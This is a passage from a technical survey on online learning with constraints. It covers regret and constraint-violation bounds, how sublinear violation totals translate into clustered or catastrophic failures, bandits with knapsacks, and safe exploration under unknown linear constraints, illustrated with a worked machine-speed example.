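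More precisely, suppose a learner guarantees an expected regret of at most R and an expected interval violation of at most B, where B is positive and at most T/2. Then

R ≥ (T/4)·e^{−4B²/(σ²T)}.

For σ = 1 and a million rounds, a regret of at most 1,000 requires an interval violation of at least about 1,175. This lower bound matches LEDGER's guarantee in order but is less than a hundredth of its size. With B = √T, the learner's regret is at least 0.46% of T, which is about 4,600 over a million rounds and 4.6 million over a billion.

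The same lower bound holds for the signed total at the end of play, even when the slopes are exact. The logarithm therefore comes from the unknown constant in the constraint. Methods that start from a safe action with a margin can avoid violating a fixed constraint despite noise, but here the second constraint leaves no margin.

### Exact values at a few points

Exact values are useful even when the learner sees very few of them. In the two-point version of Mahdavi and colleagues' algorithm, for a fixed but unknown constraint, the learner picks a random direction u of length 1, measures g at x_t + ζu and x_t − ζu for a small distance ζ, and estimates the slope as

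(d/(2ζ))·[g(x_t + ζu) − g(x_t − ζu)]·u,

where d is the number of dimensions. On average this equals the slope of a smoothed version of g, which differs from g by at most Gζ. With ζ of order 1/T, the smoothing therefore adds only a constant to the total violation. The learner uses the average of the two values to update the multiplier, and the same average counts as its violation in that round.

Regret is still of order √T, and expected signed violation is still of order T^{3/4}. The missing information increases the violation bound by a factor of d, because the estimated slope can be d times as long as the true one.

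A second measurement keeps the estimated slope at most Gd however small ζ is, because the two values differ by at most 2Gζ. An estimate from one value grows as ζ shrinks. For the corresponding problem with losses, Mahdavi and colleagues cite regret bounds of order T^{3/4} with one value per round and √T with several. For strongly convex losses, Zhang and colleagues prove that a regret bound with failure probability δ must grow in proportion to log(1/δ) when the learner sees only the loss value, compared with √log(1/δ) when it sees slopes. For a failure probability of one in a million, these factors are 13.8 and 3.7.

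Other work extends this kind of feedback to constraints that change. Aggarwal reports that Cao and Liu (2019) and Sarkar and colleagues (2026) let the learner observe exact constraint values and estimate the gradients from them. Castiglioni and colleagues handle the same restriction by replacing the learning algorithms inside their framework with ones that need only the values of the chosen action. *Safe and Efficient Online Convex Optimization with Linear Budget Constraints* (2024) considers linear constraints with random coefficients, where the learner sees only the constraint value of its own action. That value is exact for its round but a noisy measurement of the average constraint. This noise does not prevent sublinear bounds on signed violation, because only the average matters for signed violation.

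None of Aggarwal's lower bounds applies when the learner knows that every value is exact. It then knows after each round whether it broke the constraint and by how much, even if it has to estimate the slope. Noise removes that knowledge and can also ruin the slope estimate. For the machine, two exact values taken 2ζ apart give a slope of exactly 1. If ζ is one millionth and each reading has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation of the slope error is about 71,000. Taking the readings farther apart reduces this error, but for a curved constraint it also makes the smoothed function differ more from the true one.

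## When violations happen and how large they can be under a sublinear bound

With exact constraint values, the best algorithms keep hard violation at order √T or below. If the constant is 1, that is 1,000 over a million rounds. Suppose also that GD = 1, so that no single violation exceeds 1. A hard violation of 1,000 then permits any of these schedules:

- The learner violates the constraint by 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and never again.
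- It does the same in rounds 500,001 to 501,000, or in any other block of 1,000 rounds.
- It violates the constraint by 1 in every thousandth round.
- It violates the constraint by 0.001 in every round.

An inspector who checks 100 random rounds would find a violation in every one under the last schedule, but would have about a 90% chance of finding none under any of the others.

### How many large violations a total allows

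Let V be the hard violation. Every round with a violation of at least ε adds at least ε to V, so there are at most V/ε such rounds. If V = 1,000, at most 1,000 rounds have a violation of 1 or more, and at most 10,000 have a violation of 0.1 or more. For ε = 0.001 the limit is a million, which is every round if T is a million. A bound on hard violation therefore limits the number of large violations, but not the number of rounds with some violation.

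Müller and colleagues use this inequality to show that their learner is approximately safe in most episodes. Ignoring constants, their bound of order K^0.93 guarantees that fewer than 1% of episodes have a violation of 0.1 or more only after about 10⁴³ episodes. A bound of √K would guarantee this after about a million.

The table gives the largest possible number of such rounds in a million under four bounds. The last row assumes that the slack in a single round can be as large as 1.

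| Bound | Violation of 1 | 0.1 or more | 0.01 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard violation at most 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Squared violation at most 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hard violation at most 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Signed violation at most 10 | 500,005 | 909,100 | 990,108 |

A squared bound of 1,000 allows as many full violations as a hard bound of 1,000, and more small ones. Yuan and Lamperski's method rules out full violations through a separate bound of order T^{−1/6} on the violation in each round. They extend the method to several smooth constraints by combining them into one function, ln(e^{g_1(x)} + … + e^{g_m(x)}), which is never below the largest g_i(x). This function is stricter than the original constraints. If two constraints each have a slack of 0.5, it equals 0.19, so the algorithm treats the action as a violation.

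A hard bound that stays at 10 for every horizon allows at most 100 violations of 0.1 or more, however long play continues. These violations must eventually stop, but the bound does not determine when. To rule out even one violation of the maximum size, GD, the constant would have to be below GD. The projection algorithm's bound in one dimension is exactly GD, so it allows one such violation.

### Longer bursts later

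Sinha and Vaze's 2024 bound allows all of the violation to occur in the first rounds, whereas an anytime bound limits early violation more tightly. For example, if cumulative hard violation is at most √t after every round t, the first 100 rounds can contain at most 10 violations of size 1.

But any part of the bound that the learner has not used remains available. After s rounds without a violation, a burst of n full violations is possible as long as n ≤ √(s + n), which means

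n ≤ (1 + √(1 + 4s))/2, or roughly √s.

If each violation has size 1, a √T bound allows a burst of about 100 rounds after 10,000 clean ones, and about 1,000 after a million. Bursts can also keep recurring. Suppose they last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds and end at rounds 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. After k bursts, the total violation is 2^k − 1, just below the bound of √(4^k) = 2^k. The twentieth burst lasts 524,288 rounds, yet the average violation per round still tends to zero.

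Sarkar and Sinha's anytime bound has this form, but its constants are larger and it has extra logarithms, so even over a million rounds it still allows a full violation in every round.

### The published bound in rounds

Sinha and Vaze give their bound with explicit constants, 4GD·ln(2(1 + 2T))·√T, so it is easy to convert into rounds. The table gives the bound as a number of full violations for GD = 1.

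| Horizon T | Full violations allowed | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4,240 | 42% |
| 10⁶ | 60,800 | 6% |
| 10⁸ | 792,000 | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁰ | 9.8 million | 0.1% |

When the horizon T is below about 1,130 rounds, the bound exceeds T and rules out nothing. The machine can exceed its limit by at most 1/2 per round, so the bound permits a number of full-speed rounds equal to twice its value. That is 85% of the rounds when T is 10,000 and 12% when T is a million.

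These numbers are upper bounds that hold even for the worst sequence of losses and constraints, so the actual violation can be lower. It is zero if the constraint never binds. In the machine example, though, the violation reaches about half the bound even though the loss and the limit never change.

Dividing by all rounds can also mislead when the constraint matters in only a few of them. Sinha and Vaze tested their algorithm on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The constraint value was zero for a legitimate transaction and −ln(p) for a fraud, where p is the predicted probability of fraud. In the run they plot, total violation reached about 350. That is 0.0012 per transaction but 0.71 per fraud, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 49%. (The predictions came from a neural network, so the functions were not convex and the theorem did not apply.)

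### Where the violations come from

In methods with a multiplier, many of the violations occur because the price starts too low. Suppose the machine starts at full speed with a price of zero, and both the speed and the price move in steps of 1/√T. The price rises by 1/√T for each unit of violation, so it reaches the required value of 1 only after a total violation of √T. Over a million rounds, that total is 1,000. The machine exceeds its limit by 1/2 per round, so the price takes about 2,000 rounds to reach 1.

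The machine then stays above the limit for about 1,570 more rounds, because a price just above 1 lowers the speed only slightly in each round. This adds another 500 to the violation. By the time the speed is back at the limit, the price is about 1.5, which pushes the speed further down to zero. From there the machine swings between standstill and full speed, and each stretch above the limit lasts about 3,140 rounds and adds 1,000 to the violation. Signed violation never gets much above 1,500, but hard violation grows in proportion to T, at about 0.16 per round, and reaches roughly 159,000 after a million rounds.

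The exponential penalty avoids these swings but takes longer to take effect. With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the machine stayed at full speed for 4,240 rounds. With a horizon of a million rounds, the penalty weight reaches 1 only after a total violation of about 30,400, which takes 60,800 rounds at full speed. A longer planned horizon therefore makes the learner slower to react to the same violation.

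The delay can also come later. If the limit is 1 for the first 500,000 rounds and then drops to 1/2, the machine runs at full speed without violation until the drop, so the constraint's multiplier does not rise. Both methods then start from the multiplier's lowest value at round 500,001, with the same delays as before. In methods where slack lowers the multiplier, this can happen again whenever the limit is loose for long enough.

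The projection algorithm has no such delay. It incurs a violation only when a new constraint excludes its action, so the timing depends on the environment. In the shrinking-spheres construction of Balasundaram and colleagues, violations continue at regular intervals for most of the run.

Other algorithms confine the violations to a known period. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that first runs an estimation phase of t_s episodes, in which its policies may be unsafe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every later policy satisfies the constraints. No violation exceeds a constant d, so the total is at most d·t_s. This is more useful to an operator than the same total at unknown times, because the operator can supervise the first phase or run it on a test rig.

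### Harm that adds up, harm that grows with severity

If each unit of violation costs the same and the damage can be repaired, as with excess electricity charged at a fixed price, the total cost is proportional to V. The timing of violations then makes no difference, and a sublinear bound on hard violation is exactly what the operator needs.

Suppose instead that harm grows faster than the violation. Let h(v) be the harm from a violation of size v, where h is convex and h(0) = 0. Then h(v) is at most v·h(1) for every v between 0 and 1, so a total violation of exactly V causes harm between

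T·h(V/T) and V·h(1).

The lower value applies when the violation is the same in every round, and the upper value applies when every violation is of maximum size. If the harm in each round is v² and V = 1,000 over a million rounds, total harm ranges from 1 to 1,000. The worst-case harm is still sublinear in T, but in this example the bound determines the harm only to within a factor of 1,000.

Harm can also depend on how close together the violations are. Suppose each violation heats a bearing by an amount equal to its size, and the bearing loses 1% of its excess heat per round. A block of 1,000 full violations raises the excess heat to 100. One full violation every thousand rounds never raises it much above 1, although the sum of squared violations is the same. A constant violation of 0.001 raises it to only 0.1.

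### Harm that cannot be undone

If each round that violates the constraint destroys the machine with probability 0.001, the machine survives 1,000 such rounds with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%, and 10,000 with probability 0.005%. Its chance of survival is therefore 37% whether 1,000 full violations occur in a block or one every thousand rounds. With a violation of 0.001 in every round, its chance of survival is practically zero, because all million rounds violate the constraint.

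If the risk is 0.001 times the size of the violation, small violations are less dangerous, and every schedule with a total of 1,000 gives a survival chance of about 37%. For a total of V, the chance is at least 0.999^V, with equality when all violations are full. An upper bound on V therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of survival, but that lower bound falls as the horizon grows. If V = √T and all violations are full, increasing the horizon from a million rounds to a hundred million reduces the share of violating rounds from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of survival from 37% to 0.005%. To keep that chance at 99%, the learner can commit about 10 full violations in total, regardless of the horizon.

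The timing of a violation also matters, because a machine that breaks in round 500 produces nothing in the remaining 999,500 rounds. The regret bounds do not include this lost production, because they are derived for a setting where play continues after every violation and past actions have no lasting effect on the losses.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the goal of sublinear regret "implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible". In their model, the payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product μ_1·μ_2·…·μ_T. The learner may ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues require this regret to tend to zero as T grows, so the learner's total risk,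 not just its average risk per round, must approach the mentor's.

This is impossible in general unless the learner keeps asking for help at a constant rate. It becomes possible if the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations and the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online model. The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help then also tends to zero.

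*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers a sum in place of the product. The sum measures total irreversible damage and must also tend to zero. The learner sets its parameters according to the horizon, so that total risk falls as the horizon grows. With the multiplier methods above, a longer horizon instead means a longer initial period at full speed.

### Is a sublinear total a failure allowance?

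Given these calculations, one could object to presenting sublinear violation as a safety guarantee, because a bound that grows with T allows the learner more failures in a longer run.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) shows that if the limit on the failure probability shrinks like 1/√t, the total number of failures after T steps is of order √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The paper presents this as fast convergence to a policy without failures. With 100 states, 4 actions and a million steps, the formula gives 20,000 failures, ignoring constants. The bound on total failures grows without limit as T increases, even though the failure rate tends to zero.

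Sinha and Vaze recommend their 2025 method, which accepts more regret for less violation, for applications where safety constraints are "non-negotiable". With β = 3/4 and a million rounds, its violation bound is about 32, ignoring constants. If each full violation is fatal with probability 0.001, the chance of surviving 32 of them is 97%, far better than 37%. If the probability is 0.1, the chance falls to 3%. The bound stops growing as a power of T only at β = 1, where the regret bound is linear. The method makes violations rarer, which is valuable, but it still allows them in exchange for lower regret.

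Some violation may be unavoidable because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a learner in an unknown environment cannot recognize an unsafe action without trying it unless it has additional information. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) treats sublinear violation and safety in every episode as separate goals. Sublinear violation requires only that a feasible policy exists, while safety in every episode requires further assumptions, such as a known policy that is safe from the start. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violation when constraints change slowly.

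One reply to the objection is that many constraints are budgets. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) accepts that a learner may save slack from one round to offset a later violation when the constraint describes resource use, but not when it protects safety. Aggarwal likewise excludes settings in which every infeasible action is unacceptable. The reply is sound for resources, but the timing of violations still affects how large a reserve is needed. A block of 1,000 full violations needs a reserve of 1,000, whereas one violation every thousand rounds needs a reserve of only 1 if slack refills it in between. If the bound on interval violation is of order √T, the reserve needed for a guarantee also grows with the horizon. A battery of fixed size needs a constant bound, like the one Yu and Neely prove for a fixed constraint with a margin.

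The operator can also add a safety margin. If the algorithm aims for a limit that is lower by ε and has a hard violation of V against it, fewer than V/ε rounds break the true limit, because each of those rounds exceeds the lower limit by more than ε. Müller and colleagues use a shrinking margin this way to guarantee strict safety in most episodes. For the machine with V = 1,000 and a million rounds, a margin of 0.1 leaves at most 10,000 unsafe rounds and reduces output by about 100,000 units.

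The margin mainly protects against small violations. At full speed, the machine exceeds the lowered limit by 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the maximum number of full-speed rounds falls only from 2,000 to 1,667. The margin therefore hardly helps if full speed bursts the machine.

The worst case may also be rare. Müller and colleagues' learner did better in simulations than its theorem suggests, and many real constraints do not come from an opponent. But the machine's long run at full speed can happen without an opponent, because the penalty on violations starts near zero. An operator who relies on bad sequences being rare needs an estimate of how often they occur. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 have 100 full violations, the hundredth has 60,800, and each violation is fatal with probability 0.001. The overall chance of survival is then about 90%, whereas the worst-case bound alone guarantees almost no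 chance of survival. The 90% figure depends on the distribution of runs, which a worst-case theorem does not provide.

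## Bandits with knapsacks: stopping when a budget is spent

An operator can also fix a budget in advance and stop playing when it is spent. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) turned this rule into a learning problem. The name combines multi-armed bandits with the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a container of limited size.

The learner has K arms, at most T rounds and d resources. Each resource has a known budget, and we choose units so that every budget equals B.

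1. The learner picks an arm.
2. It sees the arm's reward and how much of each resource the arm used, all between 0 and 1. It does not see what the other arms would have done.
3. If the total use of any resource now exceeds B, play ends and the reward of this round does not count.

For example, a shop with B items and T customers offers each customer a price. A sale at price p earns p and uses one item. The shop never learns whether that customer would have paid more. Another arm, the null arm, earns and uses nothing, so the learner can always skip a round.

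### A total that cannot be exceeded

The last round can take total consumption at most one unit over the budget. The learner can avoid this by switching to the null arm once less than one unit remains.

Here, a round's constraint value is the amount used minus the average allowance B/T. A long-term constraint lets the signed total end at around √T, while a hard budget keeps it at or below zero at the end of every run. Hard violation can still be large under a hard budget. Suppose the machine has 500 litres of fuel for 1,000 rounds, burns one litre in each of the first 500 and then stands still. It never exceeds its budget, but its hard violation against the average allowance of half a litre is 250.

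An operator can add a hard stop to an algorithm built for long-term constraints. If the signed total never exceeds V, the learner has used at most tB/T + V after t rounds, so the budget lasts for at least T − V·T/B rounds. With V = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the stop comes at most 2,000 rounds early if B = 500,000 and at most 20,000 rounds early if B = 50,000.

### A game between a learner and a price setter

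Suppose the machine has two modes. The fast mode produces 1 unit per round from 1 litre of fuel, and the economy mode produces 0.4 units from 0.2 litres. With 500 litres and 1,000 rounds, the fast mode alone produces 500 units and stops halfway. The economy mode alone produces 400 units and leaves 300 litres unused. Running the fast mode in 37.5% of the rounds and the economy mode in the rest uses all the fuel and produces 625 units. The learner therefore has to look for the best mixture of arms rather than the best single arm. The difference can be much larger when there are more resources. If each of d arms uses up only its own resource, taking turns earns d times as much as any single arm.

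Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, find the mixture by playing a repeated game. In each round the learner picks an arm and a second algorithm, the price setter, picks a resource. The price setter then pays the learner

(reward of the arm) + 1 − (T/B)·(amount of the chosen resource that the arm used).

Time counts as a resource, and every arm uses B/T of it per round, so the payment equals the reward if the price setter picks time. For the machine, T/B is 2 and the payments are as follows.

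| Learner's mode | Price setter picks time | Price setter picks fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Economy | 0.4 | 1 |

If the learner runs fast too often, the price setter pays less by picking fuel, which makes the economy mode more attractive. Neither side can gain by changing when the learner runs fast and the price setter picks fuel 37.5% of the time each. The average payment is then 0.625, which equals the output per round of the best mixture. Multiplying the price setter's frequency by T/B gives a fuel price of 0.75 per litre, at which both modes earn a net 0.25 per round.

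Neither side needs to know each arm's average reward or resource use. Both run standard low-regret algorithms, and when outcomes are random, their average choices approach the equilibrium. The learner needs only the payoff for the arm it chose, and the price setter can work out the payoff for every resource from what that arm used.

The game also accounts for early stops. Let v be the equilibrium payment, and suppose some resource runs out in round τ. Low regret on both sides means that the learner's choices would have earned at least τv, minus an error term, even if the price setter had always picked that resource. But those payments add up to less than the reward so far plus τ − T, because the learner has used more than B units at a price of T/B each. Therefore

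reward so far ≥ τv + (T − τ) − error ≥ Tv − error,

since v is at most 1. A learner that runs out early has already earned enough to make up for the missing rounds.

### How regret depends on the budget

The payments vary over a range of about T/B, and the error grows with that range. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

(T/B)·√(TK log(dT/δ)).

This is close to the best possible rate when the budget B and the best reward are both proportional to T. When B is of order √T, the bound exceeds T and is useless.

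Badanidiyuru and colleagues had already proved a sharper bound with other algorithms. One of them raises and lowers resource prices by multiplication and picks the arm with the highest ratio of reward to cost, using optimistic estimates of both. Let OPT be the expected reward of the best policy that knows all the distributions and can react to what is left of each resource. Then

regret is Õ(√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B)).

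The first term is the usual regret from learning which arms give high rewards, and the second comes from the budget. As a share of OPT, regret is of order √(K/OPT) + √(K/B). For 10 arms and OPT = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 2% when B = 100,000 and 11% when B = 1,000.

A small budget hurts because the learner has to spend the resource to find out how fast each arm uses it. If the learner spends B/K units on each arm, its estimates of their consumption have a relative error of about √(K/B). The lower bound uses this difficulty in a problem where every arm has a reward of 1 and one arm uses slightly less of a single resource than the others. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on the upper bound for any combination of K, B and OPT.

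*Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) describes an algorithm by Agrawal and Devanur that reaches the same rate by planning for slightly less than the actual budget. *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks* (2021) proves regret of order log T for random outcomes, with a constant that depends on how clearly the best arms and the scarce resources differ from the others. But *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer, 2022) cites a proof by Sankararaman and Slivkins that order log T is possible only with a single resource and a single best arm. The two results presumably make different assumptions about the instances or the comparator.

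### Why adversarial outcomes rule out sublinear regret

Suppose a seller has 500 units and receives 1,000 offers, each for one unit. The first 500 offers pay 1/2. The remaining 500 either all pay 1 or all pay nothing, and the seller doesn't know which until they arrive.

Let a be the number of units sold in the first half. If the later offers pay nothing, the seller earns a/2, and the best allocation in hindsight earns 250. If they pay 1, the seller can earn a/2 + (500 − a), and the best allocation earns 500. The seller's shares of the best allocation are therefore

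a/500 and 1 − a/1,000.

The first share rises with a and the second falls, and they are equal at a = 333, so no way of spending the units guarantees more than 2/3 of the best allocation. As in the refund example, randomizing doesn't help. Seeing each offer before deciding doesn't help either, because later offers are still unknown.

Immorlica and colleagues use this example with a weaker comparator, the best fixed mixture of accepting and refusing. If the later offers pay 1, this mixture accepts half of all offers and earns 375. The best choice is now a = 400, which guarantees 4/5 of the comparator's reward. For any a, the seller falls short of the mixture by at least 62.5, or T/16, in one of the two cases, so regret is linear in T.

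### Competitive ratios

The usual measure for adversarial outcomes is the competitive ratio, the comparator's reward divided by the learner's. The example above gives a ratio of at least 5/4, and more phases make it worse. For example, a seller with 100 units might face ten phases of 100 offers each, with offers of 0.1 in the first phase, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1. The offers drop to zero for good after one of these phases, but the seller does not know which.

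If phase n is the last that pays, a mixture that accepts one offer in n earns 5(n + 1). The seller does best by selling about 51 units in the first phase, 13 in the second, and fewer in each later phase, down to 2.5 in the tenth. This guarantees about 51% of the mixture's reward, whichever phase is the last that pays. With 1,000 phases, the share falls to 24%. In general, the ratio of the mixture's reward to the seller's grows like half the logarithm of T/B, so it is of order log T when the budget is much smaller than the horizon.

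Immorlica and colleagues come close to this limit with the same game. They replace T in the payment formula by a parameter T_0, so that a unit costs the learner T_0/B. If the best fixed mixture earns OPT_FD, the learner earns at least the smaller of

T_0 and OPT_FD − d·T_0,

apart from regret terms. A low price lets the learner spend its units on poor offers, and a high one makes it refuse good offers. The best choice is T_0 = OPT_FD/(d + 1), but nobody knows OPT_FD in advance. The algorithm therefore guesses its order of magnitude at random. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that a guess close to the true value gives a constant ratio. The chance of such a guess is of order 1/log T, which gives an overall ratio of order d·log T. For one resource and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees about 7% of the mixture's reward, before lower-order terms.

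Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, reduced the ratio to order log d·log T and proved that this is the best possible.

Algorithms cannot compete with stronger comparators when the budget is small. Immorlica and colleagues show that against the best policy that may switch arms at any time, the ratio can be at least T/B² if the budget B is below √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a budget of 100 units and a million rounds, this bound is 100.

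### One algorithm for random and adversarial outcomes

Celli and colleagues remove the logarithm when the budget grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does for an advertiser with a fixed daily allowance. If ρ = B/T is the average budget per round, their learner earns at least a fraction ρ of the best fixed mixture's reward, minus a sublinear term. In the example with 500 units, ρ is 1/2, so the seller is guaranteed about half of that reward, compared with the limit of 4/5.

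As with Castiglioni and colleagues' fraction of ρ/(1 + ρ), a mixture that is feasible in every round explains the result. Here it plays the comparator's mixture with probability ρ and the null arm otherwise, so it uses at most ρ per round on average. The argument about early stops still works if the price setter can charge up to 1/ρ per unit.

The same algorithm, with the same settings, has near-optimal regret when outcomes are random, so the user does not need to know in advance which case applies. Its guarantee weakens only gradually as an opponent corrupts more of the random outcomes. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) applies the price-setting approach to budgets that can be refilled.

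### Spending plans

Advertising platforms such as Google and Meta forecast traffic and recommend how much of an advertiser's budget to spend in each period. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a spending plan makes sublinear regret possible again. The plan assigns an amount B_t to each round, and these amounts add up to the total budget B. The comparator must keep its expected spending within B_t in each round. The learner may deviate from the plan but must still stop when the budget runs out.

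If the plan in the 500-unit example is to spend half a unit per round, the comparator accepts half of all offers. It earns 375 if the later offers pay 1 and 125 if they pay nothing. A seller that accepts every second offer earns the same in both cases. In the second case this is only half of the 250 available in hindsight, but the comparator does no better. How good the guarantee is therefore depends on the forecast behind the plan.

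Following the plan is harder when the learner sees one random outcome per round, because the plan limits average use. Stradi and colleagues use the price-setting game again, with B_t as the allowance for round t. If ρ_min is the smallest amount in the plan,

regret is Õ(√T/ρ_min).

The division by ρ_min accounts for the learner stopping early. A learner that exhausts a budget in round τ has overspent the plan by the amount reserved for later rounds, which is at least ρ_min·(T − τ). A penalty of 1/ρ_min per unit of overspending therefore covers the reward lost in the remaining T − τ rounds.

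This bound is useless when the plan allots almost nothing to some rounds. If there are at most √T such rounds, the learner can skip them and keep the better rate. Otherwise, it caps the Lagrange multiplier at T^{1/4}/ρ and lowers every amount in the plan by a factor of 1 − T^{−1/4}, a cut of about 3% for a million rounds. Regret is then Õ(T^{3/4}). If the comparator deviates from the plan by E units in total, the first bound grows by E/ρ_min, which is 10,000 for E = 1,000 and ρ_min = 0.1.

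These bounds hold against a comparator that changes from round to round if the learner sees rewards and costs before choosing, and against a fixed mixture if it sees them only afterwards. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* also restricts the comparator's pace of spending, but does not require a spending plan in advance.

### What the hard stop leaves open

The stopping rule limits total harm but not the harm from a single choice, which the model assumes is at most one unit. If one unit means a burst machine, a budget of 500 does not prevent the first burst. The rule also does not spread the harm over time, so the learner may use the whole budget in the first 500 rounds.

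A budget small enough to protect against irreversible harm leaves the algorithm few chances to learn. A hard stop can enforce the cap of 10 full violations that kept the machine's chance of survival at 99%. But with K = 10 arms and a budget of B = 10, the term OPT·√(K/B) equals OPT, so the regret bound no longer guarantees any reward.

The operator must also be able to measure the harm after every round, since a meter that reads too low delays the stop. Stopping must itself be harmless. A shop can refuse a sale, and a firm that reaches its spending cap on language-model queries can stop sending them. But a system that controls a patient's anaesthesia can't stop in the middle of an operation, because there is no null arm and doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

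## Keeping the constraint in every round: assumptions and price

When a system may neither violate its constraint nor stop, the learner can satisfy the constraint in every round by projection if it knows the constraint before it acts. Otherwise, even the first action may violate it. Suppose the constraint is either x ≤ 1/3 or x ≥ 2/3, and the learner doesn't know which. An action x violates the first by at least x − 1/3 and the second by at least 2/3 − x. These two amounts add up to 1/3, so the violation is at least 1/6 in one of the cases. Randomizing doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the expected action.

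A learner that only has to keep its total violation small can handle this example easily. With exact feedback, it learns which constraint applies from one violation and never violates that constraint again. A guarantee that the constraint holds in every round rules out even that one violation, so the learner needs some prior knowledge.

A learner that must satisfy the constraint in every round can have linear regret even if it knows one safe action. Suppose the machine's operator knows only that zero speed is safe, and the limit can fall to zero in any round. The operator must then keep the speed at zero. If the limit in fact stays at 1/2, the regret is T/2. A sublinear guarantee therefore needs a constraint that is fixed or changes slowly.

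Even when the constraint is fixed, the learner needs a safe action that satisfies it with a margin. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, consider the constraint ⟨a, x⟩ ≤ 0, where a is an unknown vector of length at most 1 and the learner knows only that x = 0 is safe. The constraint value at 0 is zero for every a, so playing 0 reveals nothing about a, and the learner can never safely play anything else. If the constraint is instead ⟨a, x⟩ ≤ b with b > 0, every action of length at most b is safe, and the learner can use these actions to learn a.

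### Exploring around a safe action

Usmanova and colleagues (2019) and Amani and colleagues (2019) both start from a safe action and assume unknown linear constraints. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) explains that Usmanova and colleagues minimize one fixed convex function and count the measurements they need, so their result is not a regret bound. Amani and colleagues study linear bandits, where the average reward is a fixed but unknown linear function of the action. *Dynamic Regret Analysis of Safe Distributed Online Optimization* (Chang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) gives Amani and colleagues' regret as T^{2/3} log T, or √T log T if the learner knows a lower bound on the distance between the best action and the edge of the safe set. With such a lower bound, the learner can stop exploring once its error is smaller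 than that distance, because the best action is then among those it can verify as safe.

Chaudhary and Kalathil allow arbitrary convex losses. Suppose running the machine at speed x raises its temperature by a·x, and the rise must not exceed b = 1/2. The true value of a is 1, but the operator knows only that a is at most 2, so at the start the operator can be sure only that speeds of 1/4 or less are safe. The operator measures the temperature with a thermometer whose readings have random errors.

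1. For the first T_0 rounds, the learner plays random variations of the safe action that are too small to use up its margin.
2. It estimates a by least squares and computes a confidence region that contains the true a with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. It keeps only the actions that satisfy the constraint for every a in this region. With an estimate â, these are the actions with ⟨â, x⟩ + β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ b. The second term allows for the error, and is smaller in directions that the learner has tested more often.
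4. It runs projected gradient descent on this smaller set for the remaining rounds.

Suppose the thermometer's errors have standard deviation 0.1 and the machine runs at 1/4 for the first 10,000 of a million rounds. The estimate of a then has a standard error of 0.004. If the estimate is exactly 1 and the operator allows for three standard errors, a could be as high as 1.012, so the machine runs at 0.494 from then on. Exploration reduces output by 2,500 units, and running slightly below the limit afterwards reduces it by about 5,900 more.

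In general, exploration adds regret of order T_0, and the remaining error adds about 1/√T_0 per round, or T/√T_0 in total. Setting T_0 to T^{2/3} makes the two terms the same order and gives regret of order T^{2/3}, up to a logarithmic factor. Chang and colleagues obtain the same order against a fixed comparator for a network of learners, each with its own estimate of the safe set.

### Enlarging the safe set during play

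*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) improves the regret to Õ(d√T) under the same assumptions by removing the separate exploration phase. The learner keeps an optimistic set of actions that satisfy the constraint for at least one plausible a, and a pessimistic set of actions that satisfy it for all plausible a. In each round, an ordinary online algorithm proposes an action from the optimistic set. The learner scales it towards the origin, which is safe, until it lies in the pessimistic set, then plays it.

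Shortening the proposed action keeps its direction. If a direction looks attractive only because the learner knows little about it, playing in that direction supplies the missing information. Projecting onto the pessimistic set could change the direction and lose this benefit. The learner updates both sets only after it has collected enough new information, so the online algorithm restarts only about d log T times.

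In the machine example, each update comes when the number of useful readings has roughly doubled. Using three standard errors as before, the lost output is about 700 units over a million rounds, compared with about 8,400 for the method that explores first. The real confidence region has to be wider than that because it must hold at every update.

The theorem's constants are much larger. The theorem splits the regret into the loss added by shortening the actions and the regret of the online algorithm. For this machine and δ = 0.01, the bound on the first part alone is about 456,000 units, although standing still throughout would incur a loss of only 500,000. This bound also grows as 1/b, so a smaller margin makes it larger.

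The optimistic set is usually not convex, which makes the proposals slow to compute. A faster version covers the set with 2d convex sets, runs gradient descent on each and learns which one to follow. This raises the regret bound to Õ(d^{3/2}√T). In Hutchinson and colleagues' simulations, both settings of their method had lower regret than Chaudhary and Kalathil's. Yu, Neely and Wei's drift-plus-penalty method had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially.

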